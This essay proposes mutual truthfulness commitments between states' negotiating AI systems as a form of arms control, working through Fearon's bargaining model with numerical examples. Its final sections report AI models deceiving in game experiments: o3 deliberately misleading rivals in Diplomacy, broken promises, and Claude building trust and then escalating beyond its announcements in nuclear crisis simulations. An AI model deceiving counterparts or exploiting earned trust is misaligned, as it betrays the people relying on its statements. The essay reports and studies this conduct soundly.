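# Mutual truthfulness commitments for state AI systems as a form of arms control

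## What a mutual truthfulness commitment would be

A mutual truthfulness commitment is an agreement between two states that neither side's AI systems will lie to the other. Suppose two governments claim the same river valley, and each negotiates through an AI system. One government, the demander, will propose a new border, and the other, the responder, will have to accept it or fight. Before making the proposal, the demander's system asks how long the responder's army could keep fighting. The true answer is four months, because the army is running out of shells. The responder would gain most by answering two years, because a demander that believed this would ask for a small slice of the valley instead of most of it.

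A sensible demander will not believe a responder that says it has shells for two years, because a responder with shells for only four months would say the same. The demander learns nothing from the answer and has to guess. If it wrongly guesses that the responder is weak, it will demand more than the responder is willing to give up, and the two will go to war even though the responder knew its own strength all along. The answer would have been informative if both governments had already bound their systems to tell the truth and each had good grounds to think the other was complying. The proposal is for a mutual commitment because a weak responder that bound only its own system would reveal its weakness and get no candour in return.

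### Why wars happen when a deal exists

War is expensive for both sides, so both governments would have done better to agree in advance on whatever border the war produces. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that any account of war between rational states must therefore explain why they failed to reach such a deal, not just why fighting looked attractive.

His model is short. Let the whole valley be worth 1. The demander would win a war with probability $p$, and war would cost the demander $c_D$ and the responder $c_R$. Fighting is then worth $p - c_D$ to the demander and $1 - p - c_R$ to the responder. The demander prefers any share of the valley above $p - c_D$ to a war, and the responder prefers giving up any share below $p + c_R$. Every split in the interval

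$$(p - c_D,\; p + c_R)$$

beats war for both of them. This interval is the bargaining range. Its width is $c_D + c_R$, so it exists whenever war costs anything. Fearon's own illustration has two parties who can divide 100 dollars by agreement, or can each pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each (half of 100, less 20), and any division that leaves both with more than 30 is better for both.

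The result rests on assumptions that Fearon considers mild: some true probability of victory exists, leaders do not prefer a gamble to a sure share of the same average value, and the stakes are divisible. He grants that an indivisible prize, such as a throne, could in principle cause a war, but he gives this little weight because states can usually pay each other or link the dispute to other issues.

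That leaves two ways rational states can fail to reach a deal within the range. The more important one here is private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength, war costs or resolve that its rival does not. Resolve is how willing a state is to fight rather than concede, and it depends on what the state expects war to cost and how much it values the stakes. If the demander knew $c_R$, it would ask for a share right at the edge of the range and the responder would concede. Without that knowledge, a bigger demand gains more if the responder concedes but makes war more likely. Fearon shows that under broad conditions, when the demander's own war costs are not too large, its best demand carries some chance of war. Private information about strength can also lead to war. If both parties in the 100-dollar example feel certain of winning, each values war at 80 dollars, and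 no division satisfies both.

Ignorance alone would not cause a war, because the responder could tell the demander what it needs to know. But the responder also wants good terms. If any announcement won a smaller demand, every responder would make it, and the demander would learn nothing from it. Fearon proves that when the responder gives up nothing by making an announcement, a demander that does not pick its demands at random will make the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war will be as high as if nobody had spoken. He allows an exception for states that meet in similar disputes often enough to build a reputation.

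Fearon's main historical example is July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but it had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and German leaders knew that Russia would have had reason to say the same thing even if it meant to back down. States can make such statements credible, for example by mobilising troops or signing alliances, but these measures work only because a less determined state would hesitate to copy them, often because they risk war. A truthfulness commitment is an attempt to convey the information without that risk.

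The same crisis also shows the limits of such a commitment. The German chancellor avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, because pointed questions might have revealed how firmly Germany stood behind Austria. A rule about truthful answers doesn't help a government that does not want to ask. In Fearon's other case, the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, a commitment would have helped only partly. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russians, partly because they would have had no reason to believe what it said about the quality of its own forces. A truthful and trusted channel would have removed that obstacle. But Japan also could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work, and truthfulness would not have solved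 that problem.

The other reason states miss the range is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see the deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself to moderate demands ten years from now, so its declining rival may prefer to fight today. A large first-strike advantage has a similar effect. If the demander wins with probability $p_f$ when it attacks first and $p_s$ when its rival does, then no peaceful split will hold once $p_f - p_s$ exceeds $c_D + c_R$, because one side or the other always gains by attacking. Both sides may be fully informed in these cases, so a ban on lying would not prevent the war. The truthfulness agreement has the same problem, because each side will sometimes want to break it.

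### Truthfulness, honesty, lying and bluffing

Truthfulness means saying only what is true, while honesty means saying only what one believes, even if it is false. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) drew this distinction for AI systems and recommended regulating truthfulness rather than honesty, partly because a statement can be checked against the world, while nobody is sure how to read an AI system's beliefs or whether it has any.

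For rival states, the more pressing reason is that an honest system can repeat falsehoods its government has given it. Evans and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company whose spokesperson tells the public something that she believes but other staff know to be false. The company has arguably lied, even though she was honest. A defence ministry could do the same by loading inflated stockpile figures into its negotiating system, which would then honestly say "two years". A truthfulness rule would treat that statement as a breach and hold the government responsible for it. Nobody can guarantee perfect truth, so a workable rule would forbid negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that an AI system of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

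A human lie is usually an intentional falsehood that the speaker does not believe. For AI systems, Evans and colleagues drop the belief requirement and define a lie as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no effort to make it true. This definition covers a system that learned in training to give inflated numbers because they win concessions, even if no official told it to deceive anyone.

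Bluffing means pretending to be stronger or more resolved than one is in order to get better terms. Some bluffs are lies, such as the claim of "two years" in the valley. A truthfulness commitment does not cover bluffs that involve no statement, as when a government sends troops to the border that it does not intend to use.

Truthfulness, in the narrow sense that Evans and colleagues use, also does not require a system to volunteer information or even to answer. The system can decline to comment if it does so consistently. If the responder's system discusses shell stocks when they are full but declines when they are low, the demander will soon learn that silence means low stocks.

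### Why this is arms control

The founders of arms control meant something wider by the term than counting missiles. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 definition, which Michael Krepon reprints in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), is the most widely used. It starts from the interests that potential enemies share: avoiding a war that neither wants, holding down the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. Larsen's *An Introduction to Arms Control* (2002) says the term originally covered all forms of military cooperation between potential enemies for the sake of stability, and notes that arms control can even lead states to agree to more weapons of some kinds. Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) had already pointed out that measures against surprise attack need not involve disarmament "in the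 literal sense".

A limit on deception directly serves the first of these aims, if Fearon is right that misrepresentation is one of the main causes of war. It might serve the second, since states build weapons partly to show strength that they cannot prove by talking. The link to less destructive wars is weaker, but Fearon observes that states sometimes fight to demonstrate capabilities that others would not otherwise believe they had. A credible way to communicate those capabilities could give them less reason to fight.

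Some will object, with some reason, that this stretches "arms control" to mean any useful agreement between enemies. Larsen himself defines arms control as agreement to regulate some aspect of military capability or potential, and what a negotiating system says is neither. He adds that, because of the Cold War, the public expects a treaty, inspections and a means of enforcement. Krepon thinks practice has outgrown the term and proposes using a different one. By contrast, *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) blames the narrow, technical idea of arms control for shutting out forms of cooperation that would suit present security problems. The choice of term makes little difference to the substance, but anyone who applies "arms control" to truthfulness commitments should be ready to tell officials what there is to count and who will inspect it.

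A more serious difficulty is that Henry Kissinger, in one of the definitions of arms control Krepon collects, wanted it to increase the aggressor's uncertainty about success, whereas a truthfulness commitment reduces uncertainty. A demander that hears "four months" learns that an attack would probably work. In Fearon's model, this leads to a harsher settlement and no war, because the demander can now take what it wants without fighting. If Kissinger's concern is the better guide, doubt was the only thing protecting the responder. The two views differ on what causes war, and *The Purposes of Arms Control* starts from the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that a theory of arms control must rest on a theory of those causes. The same article warns that states often use arms control talks to gain an advantage, which is a reason to ask who is proposing truthfulness and what that state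 expects to learn.

### What exists already

No publicly known treaty contains a promise by states that their AI systems will not lie to each other. The proposal takes its account of war from political science, its standard of truth from work on AI systems that talk to the public, and its idea of cooperating with an enemy from Cold War strategy. Related proposals deal with other pairs of speakers or other dangers. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's model to a conflict between AI systems and humanity. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* covers what AI companies tell their own models. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone building superintelligent systems. The first binding AI treaty, which the United States signed in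 September 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, as R Street's *Five Promising Cybersecurity Measures from the First Ever International AI Treaty* explains.

The closest precedent is the League of Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1937), concluded at Geneva in September 1936. The parties undertook to stop any broadcast likely to harm international understanding through statements whose incorrectness "is or ought to be known" to those responsible. They also promised to correct statements later found to be false, and to broadcast only verified information about international relations, especially in a crisis. "Ought to be known" is a negligence standard, adopted some 85 years before anyone proposed one for AI. However, the convention covers only what stations tell the public and does not stop governments from lying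 to each other in private.

The convention's history is not encouraging. It entered into force in 1938. The Soviet Union signed at the start but ratified only in the 1980s, and then refused to accept arbitration or court rulings unless every party to the dispute agreed. According to United Nations records, the Netherlands, France, Australia and the United Kingdom gave notice of withdrawal between 1982 and 1985. France explained that its new broadcasting law no longer seemed compatible with the treaty. A state cannot promise what speakers will say once it no longer controls them, and a government that negotiates through an AI system bought from a private company might be in a similar position.

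The opening case also goes beyond what states are known to do so far. АПН's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) reports that Kirill Dmitriev, a Kremlin envoy, said in November 2026 that AI helps in preparing negotiations, and that one can ask it how a draft agreement might better reflect Russia's position. A system used this way advises a negotiator, so a commitment that covered only systems speaking to the other side would not apply to it.

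### The decisions a designer faces

The designer should first work out whether both states gain from the commitment, which requires numerical payoffs. A weak responder gives up its information rent, the extra share it gets because its rival does not know how little it would accept, and it will want to know what it receives in exchange. The estimate assumes rational states, so the designer should then compare it with how people and AI systems behave in bargaining experiments.

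If a mutual truthfulness commitment still seems worthwhile once its gains have been examined, its text needs a standard of truth that covers silence, threats and misleading truths as well as plain falsehoods. It also has to name the covered systems, meaning those whose statements to the other party fall under the agreement, and specify what happens if a human diplomat tells the lie instead. Because neither state wants to be truthful alone, the designer will probably choose a conditional commitment, which binds each side only if the other is bound in the same way. One way to uphold it might be to use the kind of agent described in *Treaty-Following AI*, which is built to obey its state except where an order would breach a designated treaty.

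Each side then has to check the other's systems, and an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. The amount of checking needed depends on how much a state could gain by cheating. Evans and colleagues mention a speaker who is scrupulously accurate for years to earn trust and then tells one high-stakes lie. A state that had answered truthfully about smaller matters for a decade would be well placed to do the same in a larger dispute. Finally, two governments that do not yet believe each other have to agree on all of this through ordinary, unreliable talk.

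## Working out whether both sides gain

A state loses something by telling the truth when it is the responder and gains something by hearing the truth when it is the demander. Whether both states benefit from a mutual commitment depends on whether each state's gains exceed its losses. The example below applies Fearon's take-it-or-leave-it model to the river valley dispute, using invented numbers. In this model, the demander makes one final offer, and the responder accepts it or fights.

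### One dispute

The valley is worth 1, and each side would win a war with probability 1/2. War would cost the demander 0.2, which both governments know, and the responder $c_R$, which only the responder knows. The demander knows only that $c_R$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.4. War is therefore worth 0.3 to the demander and $0.5 - c_R$ to the responder.

Suppose the demander offers the responder a share $y$ and keeps $1 - y$. The responder accepts if $y$ is at least $0.5 - c_R$. For offers between 0.1 and 0.5, this happens with probability $(y - 0.1)/0.4$. A refusal leaves the demander with 0.3, and an acceptance gives it $0.7 - y$ more than that, so its average payoff is

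$$0.3 + \frac{(y - 0.1)(0.7 - y)}{0.4}.$$

The fraction is zero at $y = 0.1$ and $y = 0.7$ and largest halfway between them, so the best offer is 0.4. A more generous offer would make war less likely, but it would also give more to every responder who would have accepted 0.4.

Responders with war costs below 0.1 reject this offer, so war follows 25% of the time. The demander averages $0.75 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.525$. The responder gets 0.4 when it accepts and an average of 0.45 when it fights, for an overall average of 0.4125. The two payoffs add up to 0.9375, and the missing 0.0625 is the average cost of war.

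Now suppose the responder's AI system states its government's true war cost and the demander believes it. The demander offers $0.5 - c_R$, the responder accepts, and there is no war. On average the demander gets 0.7 and the responder 0.3.

Avoiding war saves the two sides 0.0625 in total, but the demander's payoff rises by 0.175 because it also takes 0.1125 from the responder. That 0.1125 is the responder's average information rent, all of which went to weak responders. For example, a responder with a war cost of 0.4 would have accepted a share of 0.1, so the offer of 0.4 gave it 0.3 more than it needed. A responder with a war cost below 0.1 had no rent to lose. It fought before, and once its system tells the truth, it gets an offer worth exactly as much to it as fighting, so in this version of the model no responder gains from its own system's truthfulness.

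### Two disputes with the roles reversed

Suppose the same two states have two such disputes, and each is the demander in one. The table shows the sum of each state's average payoffs from both disputes, with the row state's payoff first.

| | Rival truthful | Rival not truthful |
|---|---|---|
| **Truthful** | 1, 1 | 0.825, 1.1125 |
| **Not truthful** | 1.1125, 0.825 | 0.9375, 0.9375 |

If only one state is truthful, it gets only 0.3 as responder. As demander it gets 0.525, because its rival still hides its own war cost. The rival gets 0.7 as demander and 0.4125 as responder.

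This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its rival does, a state gains 0.1125 by hiding its own war cost, so two states that choose separately will both hide it and get 0.9375 each, although each would get 1 if both told the truth. A state that tells the truth lowers its own payoff by 0.1125 and raises the other's by 0.175. Both gain from the trade as long as neither can get the 0.175 without giving up the 0.1125, so the commitment has to be conditional.

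The even alternation of roles matters a good deal. If a state is the demander in a fraction $q$ of equally valuable disputes, mutual truthfulness brings it an average gain of $0.175q$ and an average loss of $0.1125(1 - q)$ per dispute, so it benefits overall only if $q$ is above about 39%. A satisfied power that mostly receives demands would lose even from an agreement that everyone kept, and would need some other benefit in return for signing it.

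The gain also depends on how much the demander fears war. If war costs the demander $c_D$ instead of 0.2, its best offer is $0.3 + c_D/2$, up to a maximum of 0.5. At $c_D = 0.4$ it offers half the valley and every responder accepts, so there is no war to prevent, and a truthful answer would only move 0.2 from the responder to the demander. The saving is largest when $c_D$ is about 0.13, at only about 0.067 of the valley's value. So the commitment helps most when the demander is willing to risk war, and two nuclear-armed states that are already very cautious with each other might gain little from it in this way.

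### Final demands and exact answers

The truthful responder does badly because the demander can make a final offer and so keeps everything that peace saves. Suppose instead that the two governments had agreed to split the saved war costs evenly. The responder would get its war payoff, $0.5 - c_R$, plus half of $0.2 + c_R$, for a total of $0.6 - c_R/2$. That averages 0.5, which is better than the 0.4125 it got by hiding its cost. The demander would also average 0.5, slightly less than the 0.525 it could get from an ultimatum if the responder were not bound to be truthful, so it would have no reason to accept the rule for a single dispute. Over two disputes with the roles reversed, however, each state would again average 1 in total.

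It is debatable how closely real bargaining resembles an even split. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, argues that both sides tend to share the gains from avoiding war when both take part in the bargaining, in which case responders would lose less by being truthful than the table suggests. But Fey and Kenkel (2019), in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, give reasons to take the ultimatum seriously. They study disputes in which one state has private information and can misreport it. If a weak and a strong version of that state both settle, they must get the same terms, because otherwise the version with the worse terms would imitate the other. So versions below some cut-off in strength settle on common terms and stronger ones fight, which is also what happens under an ultimatum. This equivalence holds for procedures without random moves and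 for states that do not randomise. Fey and Kenkel also prove that a demander free to choose the procedure can do no better than an ultimatum.

Allowing more offers does not remove the risk of war either. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) point out that Robert Powell's model, in which the two sides can exchange offers and counteroffers indefinitely, also produces war under uncertainty. The 25% risk of war in the example is therefore not due only to the one-offer limit.

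But these results describe bargaining between states that can lie, so they don't show how the same states would divide the prize if they could not lie. An even split is unworkable while any responder can claim to have no war costs. Truthful systems would make it workable, but the demander would still have to agree to it. If a truthfulness agreement has no rule about final demands, the side making them gets the whole saving.

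The responder's loss also depends on how exact its answer has to be. Suppose the demander may ask only whether the responder's war cost is below 0.1. If the answer is yes, the demander's best offer is 0.5, because offering 0.01 less would save very little and add a 10% risk of war. If the answer is no, its best offer is 0.4, which every such responder accepts. There is no war in either case, and the responder averages 0.425 and the demander 0.575, both more than they got without truthfulness. This also removes the dilemma, because a responder that answers this one question truthfully gains 0.0125 even if its rival never reciprocates.

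This favourable result is fragile, because the cut-off has to suit the range of costs that the demander thinks possible and the responder must be free to refuse more exact questions. The demander will want to ask them, since the exact figure is worth another 0.125 to it. Still, a designer worried about information rents could negotiate over which questions the systems must answer without relaxing the requirement that answers be true.

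### What negotiation can achieve while states can lie

A truthfulness agreement is only worthwhile if ordinary diplomacy cannot do the same job. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay ask whether any bargaining procedure could guarantee peace when both states can misreport what they know and either can choose war over a settlement. They use the revelation principle to cover direct talks, mediation and arbitration together. Under this principle, any outcome that a procedure produces in equilibrium can also be produced by a simpler procedure, in which each state just reports its private information and has no reason to lie. So if no procedure of this simpler kind guarantees peace, no procedure does.

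Their answer depends on what the states are hiding. In the 1930s, Britain had a fair idea of Germany's armaments but was unsure of its resolve, meaning how far Hitler would go. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

When only war costs or resolve are private and both sides agree on the odds of victory, some procedures guarantee peace. An arbitrator can propose a division that matches the odds, which in the valley means half each. Whatever their costs, both sides find this at least as good as fighting. The arbitrator doesn't need to ask about those costs, so neither side has a reason to lie about them. Fey and Ramsay also show that every peaceful solution must look much like this one. If war costs can be as low as zero, each state must expect a share equal to its known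 chance of winning, however resolved it is. If more resolved states got better terms, the others would imitate them, and only some risk of war could discourage that.

This is awkward for the worked example, where the responder's war cost is the only secret. Without truthful AI, the two states could each get a total of 1 over their two disputes by agreeing to arbitration at the known odds. This agreement would have its own enforcement problem, because a demander averages 0.525 from an ultimatum and only 0.5 from arbitration. But it wouldn't require inspecting either state's AI systems, so anyone proposing truthfulness commitments should explain why they are better than arbitration.

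Truthfulness has a much stronger case when the secret is military strength. Here one state's private information also changes what war is worth to its rival. Let $P_D$ and $P_R$ be the chances of victory that each state would expect if it were as strong as it could possibly be and did not know its rival's strength. Fey and Ramsay prove that a procedure guaranteeing peace exists only if

$$c_D + c_R \ge P_D + P_R - 1.$$

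Suppose, for example, that each army is equally likely to be weak or strong, equally matched armies each win half the time, and a strong army beats a weak one 80% of the time. A strong state that knows nothing about its rival expects to win 65% of the time. To rule out war, the settlement must give a strong state at least 0.65 minus its war cost, and it must give a weak state just as much, because the weak state could pretend to be strong. The same holds for the rival, so together the two states must get at least 1.3 minus their combined war costs. A prize worth 1 can cover that only if those costs are at least 0.3. If they are lower, every procedure leaves some risk of war.

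*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (Liu 2021) finds that a similar condition holds when leaders and citizens gain and lose differently from war. The prize must be large enough to satisfy the strongest possible version of both states at once, whether or not voters punish leaders who back down. An outside power could make up the shortfall. If the combined costs of war in the illustration were 0.1, the outside power would have to add 0.2 of the prize's value.

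Truthful systems would make a deal possible without a subsidy. Two strong states that had each expected to win 65% of the time would both learn that the real figure is 50%. A strong state and a weak one would learn that the odds are 80 to 20 in the strong state's favor. In every case both states would know the odds, and a deal would exist however small the costs of war. When the secrets are about strength, no choice of negotiating format can achieve this.

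It is less clear how often such secrets cause wars. Fearon argues that if they often did, leaders facing a stubborn adversary should lower their own estimate of winning, reasoning that the adversary must know something they don't. He could not think of a clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders very often revise their views of an opponent's resolve. He suggests that limits on leaders' reasoning may explain more disagreements about strength than private information does. If he is right, some leaders would ignore a truthful answer too, though a specific figure from a trusted source is harder to ignore than an adversary's stubbornness.

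### A system that cannot keep quiet

So far the informed system has answered questions, and a more exact answer has at worst reduced its own side's leverage. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the damage is far greater. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know which it is, and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The defender's payoff is listed first.

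| Attacker's choice | If the defender is strong | If the defender is weak |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without any AI, the attacker's average payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from holding back, so it makes the minor attack and the defender gets 2.

Now add an AI system that knows the defender's strength, wants to help the defender, and can publish proof of what it knows. When the defender is strong, the system publishes the proof and the attacker stays away. But the attacker then takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5. The defender would have done better without the system, even though the system never lied and always did its best for the defender. Private advice can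 also backfire. In another of their examples, an AI that informs only the defender cuts the defender's payoff from 3 to 2, because the attacker knows the defender will be informed and changes its plans.

The remedy, according to Mattsson and colleagues, is to commit in advance to sending messages that carry no information, which restores the outcome that would have occurred without the AI. A truthfulness agreement could make it harder for a state to keep its system silent both when the news is good and when it is bad. Before the agreement, rivals ignored a strong state's boasts and inferred nothing from its silence. Once they believe its system, the state will be tempted to speak whenever the news is good.

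The example also leaves out the chance to make a deal, which the valley dispute has. The weak defender loses 12 when the attacker chooses a major attack over a minor one, and the attacker gains only 1. If the two could bargain and their payoffs were in comparable units, the defender could pay the attacker to choose the minor attack, and both would be better off. In the valley, a demander that learns the other side is weak asks for more land, while in the example of Mattsson and colleagues the attacker can only attack harder. The danger of revealing weakness depends a great deal on which of these is closer to the real dispute.

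### Wars that truth would not prevent

Truthfulness would not stop a declining state from attacking a rising rival that cannot bind itself to future restraint. A calculation based on Fearon's model of preventive war shows why. Suppose the disputed valley yields 1 a year, and each year's yield is worth 10% less than the one before, so that owning the valley forever is worth 10. The rising state's chance of winning a war is 0.5 this year and 0.7 from next year on. The declining state would lose 2 by fighting, whoever won.

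If the declining state fights now, it can expect $0.5 \times 10 - 2 = 3$. If it waits, the rising state will be able to demand 0.9 of the valley every year from next year on. Even if the rising state gives up the whole valley this year to keep the peace, the declining state ends up with only 1.9, so it fights. A truthful system could report what its government intends today, but the government could still change its mind next year. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when it refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, largely because it feared he would use them to press for more.

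Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, replies that this kind of war is either rare or a result of uncertainty after all. If a war ends in a settlement, that settlement must have solved the commitment problem, and fully informed states could have adopted it before fighting. If no settlement can solve the problem, the war has to continue until one side can no longer fight, and that prospect should make compromise attractive. But he admits that nobody knows what share of wars are preventive, and he asserts that they are rare without showing it. Fearon's model also offers a reason why informed states might not settle before fighting. The winner of a war dictates terms from then on, so the outcome doesn't depend on the other side keeping a promise.

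In practice the two causes often appear together. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing power, but they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon thinks the fear made them more willing to take a risk that they misjudged because they lacked information. Truthful communication might have corrected the misjudgement without reducing the fear.

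### Wars that truth could cause

In the same example, a truthful answer could start a war. Suppose the declining state wrongly expects the odds to stay at 0.5. It would then accept 0.3 of the valley a year, worth 3 in total, and the peace would hold. But its AI system asks the other side's system about future readiness, and that system truthfully answers that a new shell factory will open in the spring. The declining state now knows that its odds will get worse, so it attacks before they do.

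A state can partly guard against this by having its system refuse all questions about future readiness, including when nothing is about to change. Fearon notes that a rising state may also have reason to limit or hand over the sources of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that European powers did something similar when they let rivals gain territory in compensation. A shift large enough to justify a war is also often hard to hide. None of this removes the danger, and an agreement that required full answers about military timetables would make it worse.

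The broader objection is that doubt sometimes keeps the peace. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, analyse a small power that may or may not have acquired advanced weapons and a big power deciding whether to attack it. Some big powers would attack in any case, some never would, and some are opportunists, which attack if they learn that the small power is unarmed. The small power can let in inspectors, who in this model are never wrong, much like a perfectly truthful AI system. It has a strong reason to arm if it must reveal what it has, but if it can leave the question open, the doubt deters some attackers and partly replaces the weapons. For some values of the costs and risks, every type of state on both sides is better off with ambiguity.

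A similar effect appears in the valley. Suppose a responder secretly buys shells, which cuts its war cost from 0.3 to 0.2. Without truthfulness, it gets an offer of 0.4 whether or not it buys them. With exact truthful answers, the purchase raises its offer from 0.2 to 0.3. Weak responders could bluff instead of arming before, but truthfulness means they get a better offer each time they improve their position. An even split of the saved war costs would halve this incentive to arm.

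Ambiguity can also cause wars. In the model of Baliga and Sjöström, some opportunists attack a small power that they would have left alone had they known it was armed. Their main example is also a problem for defenders of ambiguity. Saddam Hussein told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. The United States invaded in 2003 anyway, citing the supposed weapons as its main public justification.

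Oliker, Stärk and colleagues find that states with nuclear weapons and the allies they protect choose transparency or ambiguity case by case, mostly to serve deterrence and their arms control commitments. They also conclude that greater transparency would still help stability and predictability, though it may be hard to reach, according to *New Deep Cuts Working Paper on Transparency*, a summary from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH. A truthfulness agreement can leave room for this choice. A small power could keep its rivals uncertain by refusing every question about its weapons, but it could no longer have its AI system claim weapons it did not have.

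## Checking the estimate against experiments

The payoff table assumes that a state loses if it alone tells the truth, and that two states fight less often if both tell the truth. Researchers have had language models play negotiation and war games against each other, and have had people play laboratory versions of the bargaining Fearon describes. This work weakly supports the first assumption and provides very little evidence about the second.

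### Language models playing Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players run the European powers of 1901. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once, and they don't have to keep their promises. In June 2025 the technology publication Every had language models play it. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, the players came from a pool of 18 models, each could send up to five messages before a round of orders, and the first to hold 18 of the map's 34 supply centres won.

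Firstpost's *What if chatbots do the diplomacy?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 dominated the 15 runs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro won one and DeepSeek's R1 came close to winning more than once. In its private diary, o3 wrote that it had deliberately misled Germany, which Gemini was playing, and was ready to exploit Germany's collapse. Anthropic's Claude models would not play this way, and Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* (2025) describes them as keeping to peace even when it meant certain defeat. In one game, o3 drew Claude away from its alliance with Gemini by offering the prospect of a four-way draw, then eliminated Claude and won.

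Claude's loss is not clear evidence that a lone truth-teller loses, because Claude was also peaceful and the contest did not separate the two traits. A player can refuse to lie and still invade a neighbour to which it has promised nothing.

The scoring is a bigger problem, because a game that only one player can win rewards lying to a truthful opponent but gives no credit for mutual truthfulness. If the payoff table were scored only by which state finished ahead, a liar would still beat a truth-teller, by 1.1125 to 0.825. Two truthful states would tie at 1 each and two lying states would tie at 0.9375 each, so the results would not show the benefit of avoiding war.

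404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* reports that in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, OpenAI's cooperative models had some advantage in longer games because a generous partner can avoid endless retaliation. In elimination rounds, however, OpenAI's models came last and Gemini came first.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test. The tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Each game allowed three rounds of negotiation per phase and stopped at 1925. A model's score was the number of years it survived, plus the supply centres it held, plus the years remaining if it won early, so a player that only survived earned most of the points. The prompts gave minimal instruction, to avoid pushing the models towards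 any style of play. Average scores ran from 29.4 for a small Gemma model to 41.2 for o3.

Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises made by four of the models over eight games each. One AI judge picked out the promises and another compared them with the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, broke 51%. But Kimi-K2 scored only 1.1 points more than Gemini, well within the margin of error, so it gained little, if anything, from breaking more promises.

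Many of these broken promises were probably not lies. The judges counted failures to act as broken promises, and the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's units, a type of order they often got wrong, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral.

Duffy and colleagues then ran the games without negotiation. o3, the model with the reputation for deceit, outscored Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in these games, compared with 0.65 when the models could negotiate, a gap that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to take territory from its allies. They also cite *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which traced the success of Meta's earlier Diplomacy system, Cicero, mainly to strategy rather than communication.

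The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Devstral-Small won 3 of 10 games as France with the baseline prompt and 9 of 10 with one that included the advice that holding still never wins. A government would write its own prompts, so a ranking of models is weak evidence of how truthful any state's negotiating system would be.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In the second set of contests, from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models led two fictional nuclear powers. Each pairing of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose its actual move from 30 options. Payne numbered the options from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war, but the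 models saw only the descriptions.

Payne counted an announcement as matching the action if the two were within 50 points. The table gives the results, along with each model's wins and losses against the other two.

| Model | Action matched | Went further than announced | Did less than announced | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2** | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 0–4 | 6–2 |
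| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. In the middle range, where nuclear use begins, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Payne reads this as building trust and then exploiting it. The measure exaggerates the contrast, because the conventional options sit close together on the scale and the nuclear ones far apart. A model that announces military exercises (40) and launches a full-scale assault (80) counts as matching its announcement, while one that announces a nuclear demonstration (250) and takes the next step up, a nuclear threat (350), does not. But the spacing cannot explain why Claude nearly always went further than announced, rather than less far, when it missed in the nuclear range.

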